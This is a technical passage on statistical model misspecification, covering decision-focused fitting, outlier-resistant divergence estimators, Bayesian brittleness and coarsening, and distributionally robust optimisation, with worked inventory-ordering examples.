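When the model family contains the truth, fitting for the decision needs about 1.7 times as much data as fitting first to reach the same regret. This disadvantage is modest compared with the loss from fitting first when demand is uniform. Fitting for the decision also helps less with several products, because one parameter may not be able to correct every order.

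Elmachtoub and colleagues tested this with five products whose demand was normally distributed. Their model family fixed the standard deviations at the wrong values and used a single unknown parameter for all five means. As they moved the assumed standard deviations away from the true ones, the ranking gradually reversed, and the regrets of both model-based methods stopped falling as the sample grew. The ranking also reversed in a portfolio problem, where the family again fixed the wrong standard deviations and so couldn't match the variances that the decision depended on.

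Skipping the model isn't always possible, however. If the order should depend on the weather or the day of the week, an unrestricted rule could memorise each past day's demand, which gives no guidance for a new day. Some family of models or rules is then necessary.

Most model families are slightly wrong, so a theory whose advice changes as soon as the family is slightly wrong has little practical use. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore study how regret depends on the amount of misspecification. They split regret into a constant, a term that shrinks like 1/√n and a term that shrinks like 1/n. The first two are no larger when fitting for the decision than when fitting first. Fitting for the decision targets the minimum expected cost within the family, and small estimation errors near a minimum add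 little cost. For uniform demand, ordering 0.1 too much adds 0.025 to the expected cost if the target is 1.8, but 0.1 if it is 2.30. When the family is nearly right, fitting first can have the smaller 1/n term, which makes extremely large regrets less likely.

Whether a model family is close enough to the truth depends on how much data there is. In the ordering problem with almost exponential demand, fitting the model first has the lower average regret as long as the order it converges to is within about 1.9/√n of the best one, where n is the number of days of data. That allows an error of 0.19 after 100 days but only 0.019 after 10,000. A family that was good enough for a small sample can therefore be too inaccurate for a larger one.

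*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the general case by letting the misspecification shrink as the sample size n grows. Fitting the model first works best if the misspecification shrinks faster than 1/√n, and skipping the model works best if it shrinks more slowly. At exactly that rate, fitting first has the least variance and the most bias, skipping the model has the most variance and the least bias, and fitting for the decision lies between them on both, so no method is best in every problem.

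An error's effect on the decision depends on its kind as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors barely affect the decision, including any that look, to a first approximation, like a change in the model's parameters. For example, multiplying the density of an exponential with mean 1 by 1 + t(x − 1) produces a distribution that is not exponential. For small t it is almost identical to an exponential with mean 1 + t, so fitting the mean removes almost all of the error.

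A model fitted for one decision may work poorly for another. The exponential with mean 0.78 is ideal when unmet demand costs 9 per unit, but it understates average demand by 22%. If the cost of unmet demand fell to 1, a shop that kept using this model would pay 21% more than necessary, compared with 9% more under the KL-closest model. The shop would have to refit whenever its costs changed. Refitting to past demand wouldn't protect it if demand itself changed. To guard against that, it might plan for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set.

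## What do outlier-resistant estimators converge to instead?

The shop in the previous section replaced log loss with the cost of its decision. Statisticians who worry about rare or corrupt observations also replace log loss, but with a measure of fit that limits the influence of any one observation.

Log loss, by contrast, grows without bound as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few observations to which a model assigns almost no probability can outweigh all the others. Suppose the family contains the normal distributions with variance 1 and any mean θ. In the data, 90% of observations come from the standard normal distribution (θ = 0), and the other 10% are very close to 10. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the majority's average log loss by 0.5 but lowers the log loss of each point at 10 by 9.5, so the average over all the data falls by 0.5. The expected log loss is lowest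 at the overall mean, which is 1. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating therefore both converge to 1, even though a normal distribution centred on 1 describes neither group. After 100 observations, the likelihood of θ = 1 is typically about $e^{50}$ times that of θ = 0.

Even a vanishing share of outliers can keep the maximum likelihood estimate away from a parameter that fits nearly all the data. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) repeats an example by Birgé in which the model family contains the uniform distributions from 0 to θ. Nearly all the data are uniform between 0 and 0.1, but on average two observations fall between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the sample size. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is the largest observation, because any smaller θ would make that observation impossible. As the sample grows, θ = 0.1 describes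 the data almost perfectly, but the estimate never converges to it.

The previous section showed that, for losses between 0 and 1, the extra expected loss from acting on a wrong model is at most twice the model's total variation distance from the truth. In the normal example, that distance is 0.10 for θ = 0 and 0.42 for θ = 1. The model with θ = 0, which ignores the points at 10, therefore has a much better guarantee for such losses.

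### Weighting observations by how well they fit

Basu and co-authors introduced the density power divergence in 1998. For a model with density $f_\theta$ and an exponent β > 0, it is

$$d_\beta(p_0,f_\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f_\theta^{1+\beta}\,dx-\frac{1}{\beta}\int f_\theta^{\beta}\,p_0\,dx+\text{a term without }\theta.$$

It approaches the KL divergence as β goes to 0. The middle term is an average under the truth, so a learner can estimate it by averaging over the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimating equation

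$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_\theta(x_i)^\beta\,s_\theta(x_i)=\int f_\theta^{1+\beta}\,s_\theta\,dx,$$

where $s_\theta$ is the score, the derivative of $\log f_\theta$. Maximum likelihood sets the plain sum of scores to zero. Here each score has a weight, $f_\theta(x_i)^\beta$, which is small for observations that the model considers improbable. In the normal example the right side is zero by symmetry, and with β = 0.5 the equation becomes

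$$\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-(x_i-\theta)^2/4}\,(x_i-\theta)=0.$$

The estimate is thus a weighted average of the data. An observation's pull on it is the weight times the distance:

| Distance from θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Pull | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With unlimited data the estimate converges to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is effectively 0. The equation also has a solution near 10, where the points at 10 get full weight and the majority get almost none. The divergence is much lower at 0, but an algorithm that starts near 10 can get stuck there.

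The exponent trades resistance to outliers against precision:

| β | Estimate with 10% of data at 10 | Estimate with 10% of data at 3 | Extra variance if the model is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 1 | 0.30 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.24 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.07 | 19% |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 54% |

A small exponent suppresses extreme outliers but does little about moderate ones. The loss of precision also grows steeply with dimension. If each observation consists of 100 independent measurements, an ordinary observation lies about 10 from the centre, so β = 0.5 gives it the same tiny weight as the outliers above. The estimator would then need about 400 times as much data as maximum likelihood for the same precision. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* warns more generally that in high dimensions a carelessly chosen exponent can make the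 analysis disregard most of the data.

### What these estimators guarantee

Huber's contamination model makes the goal precise. The data come from

$$P_0=(1-\varepsilon)P_{\theta_0}+\varepsilon Q,$$

where Q is arbitrary, and the learner wants θ₀. No method can recover θ₀ exactly in every case. With ε = 0.1, contamination can turn normal distributions centred on −0.14 and 0.14 into the same distribution, so even unlimited data can't separate them. The median of the data is never off by more than 0.14, the best possible worst case. The density power estimator with β = 0.5 is off by at most 0.18, which happens when the contamination sits at about 1.6, close enough to look genuine. The mean has no limit.

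In 1977 Beran proposed minimising the Hellinger distance H instead, where

$$H^2(p_0,f_\theta)=1-\int\sqrt{p_0(x)\,f_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

The squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ can't exceed 1, and H is small exactly when total variation distance is small. In the normal example, the minimum is again at 0. When the model is true, $H^2$ and KL divergence have the same shape near their minimum, up to a constant factor, so the estimator loses no precision in large samples. But $H^2$ depends on the true density, which the learner has to estimate from the data, and density estimates are poor in high dimensions.

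The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids density estimates. It uses a kernel, a bounded function that measures how similar two observations are, such as $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2}$. With X and X′ drawn from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, all independently,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y').$$

The learner picks the θ whose distribution is closest to the data in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and only needs to simulate from the model to do so. *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) states that under misspecification this estimate converges to the MMD-closest parameter, and that its sampling variance has the sandwich form.

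Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier prove a bound for any family whatever. For independent data, if $\hat\theta$ is the estimate,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{MMD}(P_{\hat\theta},P_0)\right]\le\inf_\theta\mathrm{MMD}(P_\theta,P_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof is short because MMD obeys the triangle inequality. Write $\hat P_n$ for the distribution of the observed data and $P_{\theta^*}$ for the closest model. Going from the fitted model to the truth by way of the data, and using the fact that the fitted model is at least as close to the data as $P_{\theta^*}$ is, gives

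$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_{\hat\theta},P_0)\le\mathrm{MMD}(P_{\theta^*},P_0)+2\,\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_n,P_0),$$

and the last distance averages at most $1/\sqrt n$. Other distances give bounds of the same kind, a constant times the family's distance from the truth plus sampling error. For Hellinger distance the error of the density estimate takes the place of $1/\sqrt n$. Maximum likelihood has no comparable guarantee, as Birgé's example shows.

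Under Huber's model, the bound on the distance from the fitted model to the clean distribution $P_{\theta_0}$ becomes $4\varepsilon+2/\sqrt n$. If an adversary can see the observations and then replace a share ε of them with any values, the bound is $4\varepsilon+4/\sqrt n$. In the normal example with γ = √2, the MMD estimator is identical to the density power estimator with β = 0.5. These bounds are loose there, since with unlimited data they limit the estimator's error to 0.95, while the actual worst case is 0.18.

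A bound in MMD can also allow large errors in θ. When the task is to estimate the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, the squared error of Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier's estimator is of order $d\varepsilon^2+d/n$, whereas the best possible is of order $\varepsilon^2+d/n$. The most damaging contamination lies about √d from the centre, where the genuine observations also lie. With 100 dimensions and their suggested γ, putting 10% of the data at a single point 10 away from the centre moves the estimate by about 1.1, whereas the plain average would move by 1.

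### Robust updating for Bayesians

Each of these divergences gives a loss per observation, and so a Gibbs posterior. For the density power divergence, *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* derives

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac1\beta f_\theta(x_i)^\beta-\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f_\theta^{1+\beta}\,dy\right]\right).$$

The Hellinger version replaces the bracket with $\sqrt{f_\theta(x_i)/g_n(x_i)}$, where $g_n$ is a density estimate. In one experiment, 1% of 1,000 observations came from a wide distribution centred on 5 and the rest from a standard normal. Fitting a normal's mean and variance by KL divergence inflates the variance by about half in the limit. The density power and total variation versions described the other 99% well. The Hellinger version underestimated the variance, a sign of its inefficiency in moderate samples.

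A bounded loss also limits how far each observation can move the posterior from the prior. In the normal example with β = 0.5, one observation can change the log odds between two values of θ by at most 1.26. For values of θ far from the data, the posterior has the same shape as the prior, so a flat prior over the whole line gives no valid posterior, and a badly placed prior takes more data to overcome. With the Hellinger version, updating on two halves of the data separately can also give a different answer from updating on everything at once, because each half has its own density estimate.

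A further problem is that the width of the interval depends on the scale of the loss, which changes with the units of measurement. In the weighing example from earlier sections, with β = 0.5, a weight of 1 on the loss, a correct model and measurements in grams, the 95% interval is 1.56 times too wide and covers the true weight 99.8% of the time. Recording the same measurements in milligrams makes every density 1,000 times smaller and the interval another 5.6 times wider. *Principles* argues that a weight of 1 needs no adjustment because the standard formulas fix the size of the loss, but the example doesn't support this. Jewson, in his later review, says that such losses do need calibrating.

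*Generalised variational inference*, which Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas introduced, also lets the learner change the penalty for moving away from the prior. The posterior is the distribution Q, within a chosen set, that minimises

$$n\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[L_n(\theta)]+\frac1\lambda D(Q,\Pi),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss, Π is the prior, λ is a learning rate and D is any divergence. Changing the loss addresses a wrong model, and changing D addresses a wrong prior. With KL divergence, putting weight where the prior has none costs infinitely much. With total variation distance the penalty has an upper limit, which the growing loss term eventually outweighs. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, prove that with a bounded D the posterior concentrates near the parameters with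 the lowest loss whatever the prior, under conditions on the loss and on the set of allowed distributions. A learner whose prior excluded every coin below 70% could then still reach 60%, as long as those coins are in the family. The learner gives up the property that only the KL penalty has, of reaching the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in parts.

### Brittleness

So far the model has stayed fixed while the data misbehaved. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, ask how much an ordinary posterior can change when the model changes slightly. In their theorem, the learner sees each observation only to within a distance δ. The main assumption is that no model puts much probability on any very small region:

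$$\lim_{\delta\to0}\ \sup_x\ \sup_\theta\ P_\theta\left(\text{an outcome within }\delta\text{ of }x\right)=0.$$

Most models of continuous data satisfy this. Suppose each model in the family can move by a total variation distance of up to t, for any t > 0. If δ is small enough, then for every data set of every size, the posterior expectation of any chosen quantity can range over all the values the original prior allowed. So two people with almost identical models and the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

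Their example has one observation, at 0.5, and the quantity of interest is the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. In model A, θ has a flat prior, and a larger θ puts more of the distribution near 1. By symmetry, the posterior expectation of the mean is 0.5. Model B is the same except in a tiny gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower unless θ is at least 0.999. Narrowing the gap makes the two models as close as one likes. But the observation falls in the gap, so the values of θ above 0.999 end up with about 1,000 times the posterior weight of all the rest, and the expected mean is close to 1. This is again due to the sensitivity of log loss, since a small change in total variation can change the likelihood of the actual data by any factor.

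Specifying more of the prior doesn't necessarily help. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) fixes the joint distribution of the first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to the kth power). However large k is, the posterior expectation of the mean can still be almost anything from 0 to 1 if the data are precise enough.

A Bayesian sensitivity analysis always selects the worst prior after the data are known, which is how Owhadi and colleagues answer the objection that nobody would put a gap exactly where the observation later falls. They also try to exclude such gaps by requiring the probability that each model gives the data to be within a factor of c of a reference value. In their example, the largest possible posterior expectation is then $1/(1+c^{-2})$. At c = 1 it is 0.5, equal to the largest prior expectation, but then the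 learner can't learn anything from the data. It rises to 0.8 at c = 2 and 0.99 at c = 10. If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, a tolerance of only 1% raises the limit to 0.88 after 100 observations.

They concede that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. The theorem shows that a small total variation distance between two models can't by itself guarantee similar posteriors. It doesn't cover coins or other data with finitely many outcomes, and it doesn't establish that ordinary modelling errors are likely to resemble model B. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem occurs more generally and doesn't seem to come mainly from Bayesian methodology.

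### Conditioning on something coarser

Model B's gap has its effect only because the learner conditions on a nearly exact value of the observation. If she recorded only that it lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap would have to be about that wide to have the same effect, and the two models would no longer be close. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models may be safer.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, build coarseness into the update. They suppose that the model generated ideal data X and that the learner saw a slightly corrupted version x. Instead of conditioning on X = x, the coarsened posterior conditions on the event that the two data sets have similar distributions:

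$$\Pi\left(\theta\mid d(\hat P_X,\hat P_x)<R\right),\qquad R\sim\text{exponential with mean }1/\alpha.$$

If d is KL divergence, this is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate of α/(α + n). The rate falls as data accumulate, so the data never count for more than α observations and the posterior never collapses to a point. With the fixed learning rates of earlier sections, the posterior still collapses, but more slowly.

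Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair, with half the prior on exactly 50% heads and half spread evenly over all other values. To tolerate a corruption of about 0.02 in the share of heads, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If 100,000 recorded tosses show 51% heads, their formulas give a fair coin a probability of about 1 in 2 million under the ordinary posterior and 96% under the coarsened one. With 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%. They also fit normal clusters to data from two slightly skewed groups. As the sample grew, the number of clusters kept rising under the ordinary posterior but settled at two under the coarsened one.

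This only partly answers the brittleness problem, because Miller and Dunson's stability claim concerns small changes to the data's distribution, whereas the brittleness theorem changes the model. The tempered version also doesn't resist outliers, because tempering doesn't move the posterior's centre. With 10% of the data at 10 and α = 1,250, its 95% interval for θ would settle at about 0.94 to 1.06. Resisting outliers requires a different d. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) uses total variation distance, and shows that in large samples one can approximately maximise the coarsened likelihood by reweighting the observations, within a limit, to fit the model better.

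The learner also has to choose the tolerance. If the real misspecification is smaller than she expected, the coarsened posterior is needlessly vague. Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, object that the usual way of choosing the tolerance takes dozens of long simulation runs. They add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and that it failed in a simple case in their experiments.

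### When the unusual data are real

These divergences all reach their minimum at the true parameter if the model is true, but at different parameters if it is false, even when the data contain no errors. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and someone fits a normal distribution with variance fixed at 1. The maximum likelihood estimate of the mean converges to 1, while the density power estimate with β = 0.5 converges to 0.78 because it gives little weight to long waits. A large gap between the two estimates is evidence that the model is wrong, but it doesn't show which estimate to use.

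Huber's model assumes that the 90% are signal and the 10% are contamination. Suppose instead that the numbers are extra hours of care per patient, relative to a hospital's plan, and that a tenth of the patients really need 10 extra hours. For 1,000 patients, the hospital needs about 1,000 extra hours. The robust estimate of 0 would lead it to provide none, while the mean of 1 gives the right total. Neither number is enough to plan each patient's care, because almost nobody needs exactly one extra hour and a tenth of patients need far more than zero. Planning individual care requires a model with two groups.

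The estimator cannot distinguish errors from a real minority, because the data are identical in both cases. It mostly follows the larger group, but it can follow a smaller one that is more tightly clustered. With β = 0.5, the estimate stays near 0 until about 45% of the points are at 10, then jumps to 10, because the tight cluster there scores better than the spread-out majority. To tell errors from a minority, someone has to measure the unusual cases again, since a typing error would usually disappear but patients who need ten more hours of care would still need them.

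## Does planning for the worst case protect against a wrong family?

Outlier-resistant estimators guard against bad data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against a world that may be worse than the data, by choosing the action x whose worst expected loss over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ is lowest:

$$\min_x\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L(x,\xi)]$$

Here ξ is the uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, and Q can be thought of as chosen by an adversary who has seen the action. If the set contains the true distribution, the true expected loss can't exceed the worst case. This guarantee doesn't require any model to be correct. DRO therefore looks like a natural answer to a wrong family, since it can start from the closest model and guard against every distribution near it.

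### The worst case in a KL ball

A common ambiguity set is the KL ball, which contains every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε for some central distribution P and radius ε. The adversary seems to face a search over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number. For any a > 0, let $P_a$ be P reweighted in proportion to $e^{aL}$. Writing out the KL divergence from Q to $P_a$ gives

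$$0\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_a)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-a\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L]+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{aL}].$$

Rearranging this bounds the expected loss under every Q in the ball. The bound is exact when Q is itself a reweighting $P_a$ that lies on the ball's edge, so

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{a>0}\ \frac{\varepsilon+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{aL}]}{a}.$$

The worst distribution in a KL ball of radius ε around P reweights each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. For small ε, the worst-case expected loss is approximately the ordinary expected loss plus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_P(L)}$, so planning for the worst case works like adding a penalty for variable losses. This approximation is a special case of a theorem that Blanchet and colleagues review.

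### A ball large enough to hold the truth

A KL ball around the closest model P* contains the truth P₀ exactly when its radius is at least KL(P₀‖P*), the divergence that remains after fitting. Centring the ball on any other member of the family requires a larger radius. The learner usually can't estimate KL(P₀‖P*), so the guarantee depends on her guess.

Suppose she guesses the radius exactly. The shop from an earlier section loses 1 for each unsold unit and 9 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is uniform between 0 and 2, and the closest exponential distribution has mean 1. The exponential's expected log loss is 1.000 and the entropy of the true distribution is log 2 = 0.693, so a radius of 0.307 is just large enough to include the true distribution.

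For an order q and a between 0 and 1/9, the dual formula needs

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[e^{aL}]=\frac{e^{aq}}{1+a}+\frac{10a\,e^{-q}}{(1+a)(1-9a)}.$$

For a fixed a, this is smallest at $q=\log\!\big(10/(1-9a)\big)/(1+a)$, where it equals $e^{aq}$. Substituting this into the dual formula gives the lowest cost that the shop can guarantee:

$$\min_{0<a<1/9}\ \frac{0.307}{a}+\frac{\log\!\big(10/(1-9a)\big)}{1+a}$$

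The minimum is at a ≈ 0.089. The shop orders 3.60 and has a guaranteed cost of 7.05. Since demand never exceeds 2, an average of 2.60 units go unsold, so the true cost is 2.60. That is twice the 1.30 the shop would have paid by trusting the wrong model.

The guarantee holds, but the shop has paid for extra stock to cover demand that never occurs. In the worst distribution, demand exceeds 3.60 on one day in ten, and on those days the excess averages about 5.1. The exponential already overstates high demand, and the worst distribution overstates it further. A smaller radius doesn't help here, because every positive radius raises the order above 2.30, which was already too high.

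The same ball works very well if unmet demand costs only 1 per unit. The closest model's order is then 0.69 and the best order is 1.00, and the ball of radius 0.307 raises the order to 0.99. The adversary still adds days of high demand, but this now helps because the model's order was too low. The shop cannot tell from the method which of the two situations it is in.

### Other ambiguity sets

A KL ball can only reweight outcomes that P considers possible. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other:

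$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\pi}\,|\xi-\xi'|,$$

where π ranges over the joint distributions in which ξ follows Q and ξ′ follows P. Uniform demand is 0.324 from the exponential with mean 1. Raising demand by one unit above the order costs the shop 9, so the adversary can add almost 9 times the radius to the expected cost by making demand enormous on very few days. That addition is the same for every order. The Wasserstein ball therefore leaves the order at 2.30 and changes only the guarantee.

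Wasserstein balls do change other decisions. Blanchet and colleagues show that in linear regression, letting the adversary move the inputs, within a limit on the average squared distance, is equivalent to the square-root lasso, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. This may explain part of that method's success on new data, but the fitted function is still linear.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering DRO in 1958, in a study of this same ordering problem. Scarf considered every demand distribution with a given mean and variance, instead of using either kind of ball. With the true mean of 1 and variance of 1/3, his rule gives an order of 1.77.

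| Ambiguity set | Order | Guaranteed cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trust the closest exponential) | 2.30 | none | 1.30 |
| KL ball around the exponential, radius 0.307 | 3.60 | 7.05 | 2.60 |
| Wasserstein ball around the exponential, radius 0.324 | 2.30 | 5.22 | 1.30 |
| All distributions with the true mean and variance | 1.77 | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| KL ball around the true distribution, radius 0.307 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

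Kuhn and co-authors warn that sets like Scarf's always include some implausible distributions, which more data can't remove. Scarf's set still does far better here than either ball around the exponential, because the shop can estimate a mean and a variance without assuming a shape for demand.

### What the ball is centred on

The last row of the table shows roughly what happens when the shop centres the ball on a very large sample of observed demand. The shop then also has to consider whether the radius shrinks as data accumulate and whether it wants the radius to shrink.

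The gambler can bet on heads at even money and has seen heads on 60% of her flips. A KL ball around the observed frequency includes a fair coin if its radius is at least 0.0204, and then the worst case of betting is no better than refusing. If she sets the radius to 1.92/n, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval in large samples, she starts betting after about 95 flips. If she fixes the radius at 0.03, she never bets, even after a million flips.

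With the shrinking radius, the decision converges to the best one as data accumulate. Kuhn and co-authors explain that if the centre converges to the truth and the radius goes to zero, the DRO problem becomes the ordinary problem under the truth. The fixed radius makes sense if somebody may swap the coin before the bet, because more flips of the old coin give no information about the new one. If nobody will swap it, the caution of the fixed radius has no benefit in the long run.

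A ball around a fitted model has neither advantage. If the radius shrinks, the ball closes in on the KL-closest model, and the shop ends up ordering 2.30. If the ball stays large enough to contain the truth, the shop orders 3.60 however much data it collects, because the radius has to cover the family's error as well as the sampling error.

A KL ball centred on the data contains only reweightings of past observations, so after 20 days the adversary can propose only demands that the shop has already had. If the true distribution is continuous, no such ball contains it, whatever the radius, so its long-run guarantee comes from convergence rather than from containing the truth. A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous distribution, but in high dimensions a small ball contains the true one only when the sample is enormous.

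### When the adversary changes nothing

DRO may return the same decision as ordinary training, even with a fixed radius and a real risk that conditions will change. Hu, Niu and colleagues (*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, 2016) proved this for classifiers judged by their error rate.

A classifier's loss on each case is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the adversary can only move probability from the correct cases to the errors. With a KL radius of 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes about 50% in the worst case, and 20% becomes about 66%. The worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution also has the lowest worst-case rate (unless the worst case is already 100%).

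In practice, developers train classifiers on a smoother loss, such as log loss. Hu and colleagues show that DRO then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which punishes bad mistakes more heavily. If the family includes every possible classifier, one of the DRO solutions makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. When the family is limited, the steeper loss mainly makes the result more sensitive to outliers.

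They trace the problem partly to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. They propose dividing the data into groups, such as classes or places of collection, and letting the adversary change only the groups' proportions. In their test on a letter-recognition data set, the error rate under the worst change in class proportions was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for DRO and 22.5% for the grouped version. Without any change, the grouped version had a higher error rate than ordinary training, at 19.3% against 14.3%. The method also requires knowing in advance which proportions might change, and it offers no protection if the cases within a group change.

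### Hard cases and bad data

DRO adds weight to observations that outlier-resistant methods discount, as the mistyped coin in the first section showed. For an observation with log loss ℓ, the density power estimator's weight is $e^{-\beta\ell}$, which falls as the loss grows, while the KL adversary's is $e^{a\ell}$, which rises.

In a simplified version of the hospital example, a tenth of the patients need exactly 10 extra hours of care and the rest need none. Under squared error, DRO with a KL radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise that share to 25.7%, so its estimate is 2.6 hours rather than the mean of 1. With a radius above 0.51, the estimate is 5 hours, midway between the two groups.

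This extra weight may be desirable if the tenth are real patients. Blanchet and colleagues cite Duchi and Namkoong, who argue that DRO can protect minorities for whom a model performs badly. But if the tenth are typing errors, DRO magnifies their effect. Blanchet and colleagues note that a DRO estimator can have a higher mean squared error than ordinary fitting in large samples. They see more reason to use it when data are scarce relative to the problem, or when the decision-maker cares about a different risk.

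### Ambiguity sets built from a posterior

A Bayesian can use her posterior to decide what the set should contain. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin introduced one way of doing so in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021). They put a KL ball around each model in the family, find the worst expected loss in each ball, and average the results over the posterior:

$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi(\cdot\mid\text{data})}\left[\ \sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(x,\xi)]\right]$$

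Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that this average isn't the worst case over any single set. They propose two sets instead. One is a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution, which is the mixture of the models weighted by the posterior. The other contains every distribution Q whose KL divergence from the models, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε.

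The first set can be useless even when the model is simple. The dual formula requires $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{aL}]$ to be finite for some a > 0. If the shop combines its exponential family with the standard prior, the predictive distribution has such a heavy tail that this expectation is infinite for every a > 0. Every order then has an infinite worst-case cost, however small the radius. The second set avoids this problem. For exponential families, it reduces to a KL ball around a single member of the family.

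The posterior helps when a small sample leaves the learner unsure which member of the family fits best, but it doesn't protect against a wrong family, because it still concentrates on the KL-closest model as the sample grows. Both the average-divergence set and the criterion of Shapiro and co-authors then reduce to a KL ball around that model, so the shop again orders 3.60.

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, therefore replaced both the posterior and the measure of distance. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the bounded distance from the previous section:

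1. Put random weights on the observations, which represents uncertainty about the true distribution without assuming a model.
2. Find the parameter whose distribution is closest in MMD to the weighted data.
3. Repeat many times, and average the resulting distributions to get the centre of the ball.
4. Take the worst case over all distributions within a chosen MMD of that centre.

They prove that, with high probability, the centre's distance from the truth is at most

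$$\inf_\theta\mathrm{MMD}(P_\theta,P_0)+C_n,$$

where $C_n$ is a known quantity that shrinks like 1/√n. A ball with this radius gives a valid guarantee. The first term is the family's remaining error, and it doesn't shrink, so the ball still has to stay large if the family is wrong. But the learner can approximate an MMD from samples alone, without knowing the truth's entropy, so she has a better chance of choosing a sensible radius.

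They tested the method on an ordering problem with 20 observations, in which unsold units cost 3 and unmet demand cost 8. Demand came from two groups of equal size, but the model allowed only one. The ordinary posterior concentrated between the groups, and the methods based on it needed a very large radius to include the true distribution. The new posterior put weight near both groups and led to cheaper orders. But an MMD ball around the raw data did about as well, as one would expect, since it uses no model family and so can't be harmed by a wrong one. With one product, its average cost was lower than the new posterior's at most small radii, though its variance was higher. With five products, it did better on both.

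The new method had a clearer advantage when outliers made up 10% or 20% of the training data and were absent from the test data. An ordinary ball around the data and a ball around the ordinary posterior then both have the wrong centre. Without outliers, the earlier Bayesian sets did better, and they also took less computation.

### Penalising distance instead of limiting it

A ball has a sharp edge: the decision-maker considers everything inside equally seriously and ignores everything outside. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control methods from engineering, also use a softer criterion. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays for its distance from a baseline model P:

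$$\min_x\ \sup_Q\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}=\min_x\ \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]$$

A high price λ expresses trust in the model. If V is the value of this minimum and x the action that attains it, then for every possible truth,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(x,\xi)]\le V+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P).$$

The decision-maker can now get a guarantee without guessing how wrong the model is, because the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. For the shop, λ = 11.2 gives an order of 3.60 and a bound of 3.60 + 11.2 × KL. At a KL divergence of 0.307, the bound is 7.05, the same as for the ball. So the softer criterion doesn't improve the shop's decision, and λ is as hard to choose as the radius was. At λ = 9 or below, every order has an infinite worst case.

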